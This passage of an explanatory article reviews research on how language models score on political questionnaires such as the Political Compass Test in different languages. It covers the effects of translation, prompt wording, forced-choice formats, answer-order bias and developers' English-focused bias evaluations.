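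GPT-3.5 does not fit this explanation in French, where it moves towards the centre on both axes. Its French answers are also the most sensitive to the choice of translation. For most models, the average answers to each statement in the official and DeepL French versions correlate at about 0.93 to 0.97, but for GPT-3.5 the correlation is 0.83.

### Another questionnaire and assigned identities

The third check used IDR Labs' *Political Coordinates Test*, which has 36 questions on subjects such as the minimum wage, immigration and the death penalty. Like the Political Compass Test, it gives an economic and a social position. In October, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral scored robustly further left on economics in Spanish than in English. GPT-3.5 did not show the shift to the right it had shown with the official compass questionnaire.

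Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that differences between languages persist on the IDR Labs test, but in a different pattern. Only Mistral's economic shift in Spanish matches the official compass results. The paraphrased compass results are a closer match, because on both tests GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral score further left in Spanish and GPT-3.5 does not shift. This is another reason to suspect that the original English compass wording affects the economic comparison, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4o also shifts left on the paraphrased compass and has no robust economic shift on the IDR Labs test.

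The size of the IDR Labs shifts is hard to compare with compass points. The test has no published scoring weights, so in April, Levy Yeyati and colleagues split the questions into 18 economic and 18 social questions and weighted them equally. On the resulting scale, which appears to run from -1.5 to 1.5, the five models scored 0.08 to 0.15 points further left on economics in Spanish, or 3 to 5 percent of the scale.

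Assigning a political identity also changes the shifts. The researchers asked the models to answer as supporters of five Argentine political traditions, including Peronism and the libertarian movement associated with President Javier Milei. In the April tests, Mistral with no identity scored 1.75 points further left on economic questions in Spanish than in English. As a *radical*, a supporter of the centrist Radical Civic Union, it scored 1.25 points further right in Spanish. In the October study, Mistral's robust shifts disappeared when it had an identity, while Qwen had robust shifts only with one.

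These identities may mean different things in different languages. A model's training data probably contains far more about *macristas*, the supporters of former president Mauricio Macri, in Spanish than in English or French. The results therefore show only that a shift measured with a neutral prompt may not carry over to a conversation in which the user has described a political position, not that the original shifts were wrong.

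### What the developers test

People who use a chatbot in French normally do not see its answers in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that these users therefore cannot complain about unequal treatment or switch products because of it. They also argue that regulators and researchers examine political content mostly in English, which gives companies little reason to spend money on other languages.

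The study has no data on what companies spend, and differences in training text could produce the same shifts. Weeber and colleagues found that training two models on English manifestos also shifted their answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian, which is evidence against the idea that attention to English leaves other languages unchanged.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published evaluations focus on the United States. For the detailed evaluation in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used what it calls "U.S. English interactions". It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, wording each topic from five political perspectives ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or personal political opinions.

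OpenAI writes that early results suggest the same main types of bias occur in other regions, but it gives no figures by region or language. Even if the types are the same, a model could show more bias in French than in English. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, but it doesn't break that figure down by language.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asked models to help with opposite sides of the same issue and checked whether both responses were equally good. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94 percent of the pairs, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic assessed only American politics. It doesn't specify the language of the prompts, but its documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, gives only English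 examples and mentions no other language. Anthropic still runs evaluations of this kind before each launch, and in 2026 it reported scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic has published the prompts, so other researchers could translate them. Comparing a model's responses to opposing requests in French would be less vulnerable to translation problems than a questionnaire score, because a general weakness in French would affect both responses. A translation that made only one side's request sound more extreme would still distort the result.

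## Three hundred ways of asking the same questions

Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test but kept the instructions and answer options the same. Other researchers have kept the statements and changed other parts of the prompt, such as how firmly it requires an answer and the order of the options. Some of these changes can shift a score as much as changing the language does.

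### Models that did not have to choose

By February 2024, twelve papers had given the test to a language model. Röttger and colleagues reviewed them in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that ten used a forced choice and only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts. In one of the twelve, España-Bonet asked Google's Bard the questions in English, German, Spanish and Catalan. Bard scored on the libertarian left in all four languages, while GPT-3.5 refused to give an opinion.

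Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models in English, with randomness turned off. These were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the Mistral-based model Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first experiment, the prompt listed the four answers but did not tell the model to pick one. Zephyr and three of the GPT models never picked an answer, and the fourth GPT model did so once. The older Mistral picked an answer most often, for 76 percent of the statements.

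Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals.

Next, they added increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The strongest added that if it didn't, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The older Mistral always complied, and the GPT-3.5 models gave usable answers to at least 81 percent of the statements. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. GPT-4 hardly responded to any of the instructions, so it had no meaningful compass score under this procedure. Newer models are easier to test this way. In tests by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave a usable digit almost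 every time.

A model that takes no side when asked normally can still lean differently in different languages when forced to choose. Users may never see this difference. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by estimating separately whether a model answers at all and which way its answers lean. It finds that models often avoid ideological questions.

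The wording of the request mattered too. Röttger and colleagues tried ten phrasings on Mistral and GPT-3.5. Mistral scored -3.6 and -5.2 when asked for its "perspective" on each statement, and -6.0 and -3.5 when asked how it "perceives" each statement. "Perceive" moved Mistral to the left, but GPT-3.5 had scored closer to the centre with that verb than when told to state its opinion. Across the phrasings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23.

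### From agreement to disagreement in free text

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options. They asked the two models to take a clear stance in a blog post, on a podcast or in one of eight other situations. GPT-4 sorted the free-text answers into agreement, disagreement and neither. Its labels matched those of two researchers for 99 of 100 Mistral answers and all 100 GPT-3.5 answers. The Pakistani study did not include this check.

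On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as more right-wing and more libertarian. Judging by their percentages, GPT-3.5 seems to have changed its answer on 6 economic statements, 4 of them towards the right, and on 13 social statements, 11 of them in the libertarian direction. Mistral appears to have changed its answer on 10 economic statements, 7 of them towards the right, and on 13 social statements, 9 of them in the libertarian direction. The economic changes are too few to establish a direction.

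The libertarian shift may have little to do with politics. Agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the 43 social statements, or 72 percent. If a model agreed less often in free text, whatever the subject, about 9 of 13 changes would be in the libertarian direction, and Mistral had 9.

Some researchers accept these limits and keep the forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons and restricts its conclusions to positions on this test. It also relies on Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. But a consistent format helps a comparison between languages only if it affects the model the same way in each language, and Rozado tested only in English.

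### Prompt wording and further training

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of the procedure affect the score. They used small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 with ten prompts from Röttger and colleagues. They also varied three settings that control how a model chooses its words, including temperature, which sets how random the output is.

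The technical settings made little difference. Temperature had no measurable effect on any model. The number of alternative continuations a model compares before answering affected Falcon. The paper's table also shows an effect on Llama's social score, which the text doesn't mention. Prompt wording significantly changed all four models' economic scores, but only Gemma's social score.

Kamal and colleagues then gave each model a little more training on one of eight datasets. Four were political, such as news articles labelled left or right, and four were neutral, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. The neutral texts changed the scores about as often as the political ones. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.4.

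Training Mistral on scientific summaries probably changed how it responds to the questionnaire format, for example how readily it agrees with statements. The summaries are very unlikely to have taught it new economic views. A large difference in coordinates can therefore arise without a political cause. This objection applies less to Weeber and colleagues' experiment with party manifestos, where training on left-wing and right-wing texts in the same format moved the answers in opposite directions.

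### Sampling 300 combinations

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues varied both the prompt and the language. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4B to 32B) in 14 languages, apparently those with an official version of the test. They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, because users often compress models to save memory.

They varied eight things, including the language, the wording of the instruction (five versions), whether an introductory note described the test, and whether the statement or the options came first. The answer labels could be capital letters, small letters, or numbers starting from 1 or 0. The options could appear in four orders. In some tests the model also had to play a political role, with ten descriptions of each role.

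Without a role there are 13,440 possible combinations, and with one there are 134,400. Testing them all would take too long, so the researchers drew 300 for each model, precision level and role. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which makes the options within each setting appear about equally often. Each language appears in about 21 of the 300 combinations, each instruction in 60, and each type of label in 75. The model answers all 62 statements under each combination drawn.

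This design averages the effect of language over many ways of asking, so one badly translated instruction has limited influence. But the sample is too small to show reliably how the settings interact, such as whether an instruction that works well in English fails in Persian.

### Reading the probabilities of the answers

The models in the main experiment did not write anything. Before a language model produces its next word or symbol, it calculates a score for every candidate. Debevc and colleagues read the scores of the four answer labels at that point and converted them into probabilities that add up to 1. They then weighted each answer's contribution to the coordinate by its probability:

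expected contribution = sum over the four answers of (probability × contribution)

An invented economic statement shows how this works. The numbers in the second column are compass points.

| Answer | Contribution | Probability in English | Probability in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | -0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disagree | -0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Agree | +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strongly agree | +0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
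| Expected contribution | | +0.18 | +0.09 |

"Agree" is the most likely answer in both languages, so a test that records only the top answer would show no shift. Comparing the probabilities shows one without repeated runs.

They also reveal a problem with turning randomness off, as Barmettler and others did. Debevc and colleagues recalculated the results of the four largest models at different temperatures. At low temperatures the answers looked more consistent, but they depended more on small changes in the prompt, and the total variation stayed about the same. A model can therefore give identical answers to a repeated prompt and still answer differently when the wording changes slightly.

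The method ignores everything the model might have produced other than the four labels. Even if a model would almost certainly have replied that it has no opinions, the calculation rescales the tiny probabilities of the labels until they add up to 1. Every answer is usable, but only because the model cannot decline to answer. A 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, which Röttger and colleagues cite, found that such probabilities do not match the answers chat models give in text.

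### Why four orders cancel a habit

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list or the letter in front of it. On this test, that bias can look like a political view. Debevc and colleagues describe a model that always picks the first option, which in the usual order is "strongly disagree". They put its score at about (0.0, +4.36), which is clearly authoritarian, although its answers do not depend on the content of the statements.

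The score is this far from the middle because 31 social statements push it one way and 12 push it the other. The 12 cancel out 12 of the 31, leaving 19 extreme answers that each move the score about 0.23 points, or about 4.4 points in total.

The argument about position still holds, but the sign appears to be wrong. Strongly disagreeing with everything should produce a libertarian score, as it did in Helwe and colleagues' Thai tests. A model would get the authoritarian score of +4.36 by always picking "strongly agree", as would happen if that option came first.

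To cancel such habits, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the order of the labels, or both. The table shows the social score for two habits, with the sign corrected.

| Options as listed | Always picks the first option | Always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly disagree ... D strongly agree | -4.36 | -4.36 |
| A strongly agree ... D strongly disagree | +4.36 | +4.36 |
| D strongly disagree ... A strongly agree | -4.36 | +4.36 |
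| D strongly agree ... A strongly disagree | +4.36 | -4.36 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Reversing only the answers would be enough to detect either of these habits on its own. With all four versions, the researchers can also tell whether a model is choosing an answer by its position or by its letter.

The effects of the four orders cancel out across all 300 combinations. But each combination seems to use only one order, so the 21 or so combinations in a single language may not contain the orders in equal numbers. The researchers adjust for this when they estimate the effect of language, but apparently not in the averages they plot for each language.

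Reordering can't correct a habit of agreeing, like the one that distorted many of Helwe and colleagues' results, because a model can still choose "agree" in all four versions.

### How much language moves the score

Debevc and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in the coordinates comes from each setting. Language was one of the largest influences, often shifting the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 compass points. If this figure is a standard deviation across the languages, as the method implies, two languages picked at random would typically differ by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and the two most different of the fourteen would be around 2 points apart.

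Instruction wording also had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all seven models larger than 1B. So did answer labels, except on the social axis in Qwen 8B. With 5,400 tests per model, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. The researchers describe the shifts as non-trivial and say instruction wording and option order were important in some of the social results. Placing the options before the statement mattered less than language, and numerical precision mattered least.

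GPT-3.5's scores differed by 1.7 points on the economic axis and 2.5 on the social axis between two of the ten instruction wordings Röttger and colleagues tested. That is about the gap one would expect between the most different of Debevc and colleagues' fourteen languages, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

The size of the shifts did not depend in any simple way on how much text exists in a language. Giving the test in Slovenian, Bulgarian or Persian could move the coordinates about as much as giving it in French or German. Gurgurov and colleagues, by contrast, found that Slovenian stood out.

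The translation of the 62 statements never changed. The translation of the answers, such as the French for "strongly agree", probably didn't either, since the labels that varied were letters and numbers. Either translation could therefore still explain the more libertarian French scores that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found.

### Political roles across languages

The models took the test without a role, as a centrist, and as a supporter of each quadrant of the political compass. Changing the language usually left these groups in the same order. For example, a model playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to the left-libertarian region than to the authoritarian right in every language. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models use largely the same political map in all languages, and that translation and vocabulary shift the coordinates slightly.

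The test is easy to pass, because scores differ much more between roles than between languages. Gemma 12B scored -2.73 on the economic axis without a role, -7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. A shift of 0.8 points could not reverse that order. The result shows that the models understand political roles in many languages, but they could still have different default opinions in French and English.

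When playing an authoritarian left-winger, nearly all the models moved left in their economic answers, but their social answers did not become consistently authoritarian. In an English follow-up, Gemma 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. That answer fits a reasonable idea of the role, but the questionnaire counts it as libertarian.

### A central score made of strong answers

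The smallest model, Gemma 1B, scored close to (0, 0) in every role. To find out why, Debevc and colleagues looked at its most likely answer to each statement. They counted how often that answer leaned towards the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models, and how often it was one of the two strong options. These are the results without a role, in percent:

| Model | Leans left, economic | Leans libertarian, social | Strong answer, economic | Strong answer, social |
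|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 79 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 57 | 61 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | 65 | 52 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 70 | 61 | 57 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59 | 60 | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65 | 64 | 74 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67 | 69 | 67 | 66 |

Every statement has two answers on each side of its axis, so a model that answers at random will lean left about half the time. On the social axis, a model that disagreed with everything would score 72 percent libertarian, because agreement is authoritarian for 31 of the 43 statements and libertarian for the other 12. The researchers therefore calculated the libertarian share separately for each group and averaged the two. Constant disagreement then scores 100 percent in the first group and 0 percent in the second, for an average of 50.

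Gemma 1B scored exactly 50 percent on both axes in every role, though its answers were far from moderate. Almost four in five were strong, but these pointed in both directions equally often and cancelled out. Gemma 27B scored nearer the centre when told to be a centrist because it gave milder versions of much the same opinions. It chose a strong answer to only 21 percent of the economic statements, down from 61 percent, but 64 percent of its answers still leaned left.

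Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left in Gurgurov and colleagues' study. This may not show that political views grow stronger with model size, because the same pattern would appear if small models often failed to respond to what the statements mean.

The same could be true of languages that a model handles badly. Debevc and colleagues report the shares averaged over all fourteen languages, so their published results don't show whether a model's answers lean less consistently in Slovenian, for example, than in English.

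### Writing an answer first

In a smaller experiment, the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. Debevc and colleagues then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four labels as before, so each model classified its own answer. The Qwen models did this both with and without their reasoning mode.

The table gives the average differences in compass points. Negative numbers mean further left or more libertarian.

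| Comparison | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Free text first, compared with direct choice | -0.65 | -0.72 |
| Reasoning and free text first, compared with direct choice | -1.91 | -1.54 |
| Qwen with reasoning, compared with Qwen without | -0.33 | -0.20 |

The first two rows are based on only 12 matching prompts per model. Both rows show a significant difference when the matched pairs are treated as separate observations. But prompts given to the same model are not independent, and when the researchers allowed for that, the intervals for the first row included zero. Writing an answer first may therefore move the score by more than half a point, or it may have no consistent effect.

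The third row comes from many more matched tests. Its economic shift is fairly certain, with an interval from -0.56 to -0.18, but its social shift is not, and Qwen 8B moved the other way. Judging by the first two rows, reasoning adds about 1.3 points to the economic shift, four times as much as in the direct comparison. Those rows may cover different mixes of models, but a gap that large is another reason not to rely on the exact figures. The two Qwen modes also used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

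Errors in classifying the text seem to be a minor problem for most of these models. When an answer ended with an explicit position, the option chosen afterwards matched it 95 percent of the time. The rate was lower for Gemma 1B (75 percent) and Gemma 4B (88 percent).

The free-text answers were more libertarian on average, as Röttger and colleagues had found. But they moved left on economics, whereas the earlier study reported a move to the right. The results may not conflict, because the earlier study found so few economic changes and the later one had so few matching prompts.

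### Free text in a second language

The comparison between formats covers only English. A language shift measured in free text is related to one measured by forced choice as follows:

free-text shift = forced-choice shift + (effect of free text in the second language - effect of free text in English)

If free text lowers a model's score by 0.7 points in both English and French, the shift between the two languages stays the same. If it lowers the French score by 1.7 points instead, the shift changes by a full point, which is more than the typical effect of language in this study. Debevc and colleagues measured the effect of free text only in English. The Pakistani study and Nadeem and colleagues used free text in many languages but did not give the same models a forced choice.

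Computing time is one obstacle. Reading the probabilities in fourteen languages took about 40 hours of GPU time, while generating the answers in English alone took 672. At that rate, generating them in all fourteen languages would take more than 9,000 hours. A useful test could be much smaller, with two languages, a few dozen matching prompts in each format, and native speakers to label a sample of the answers.
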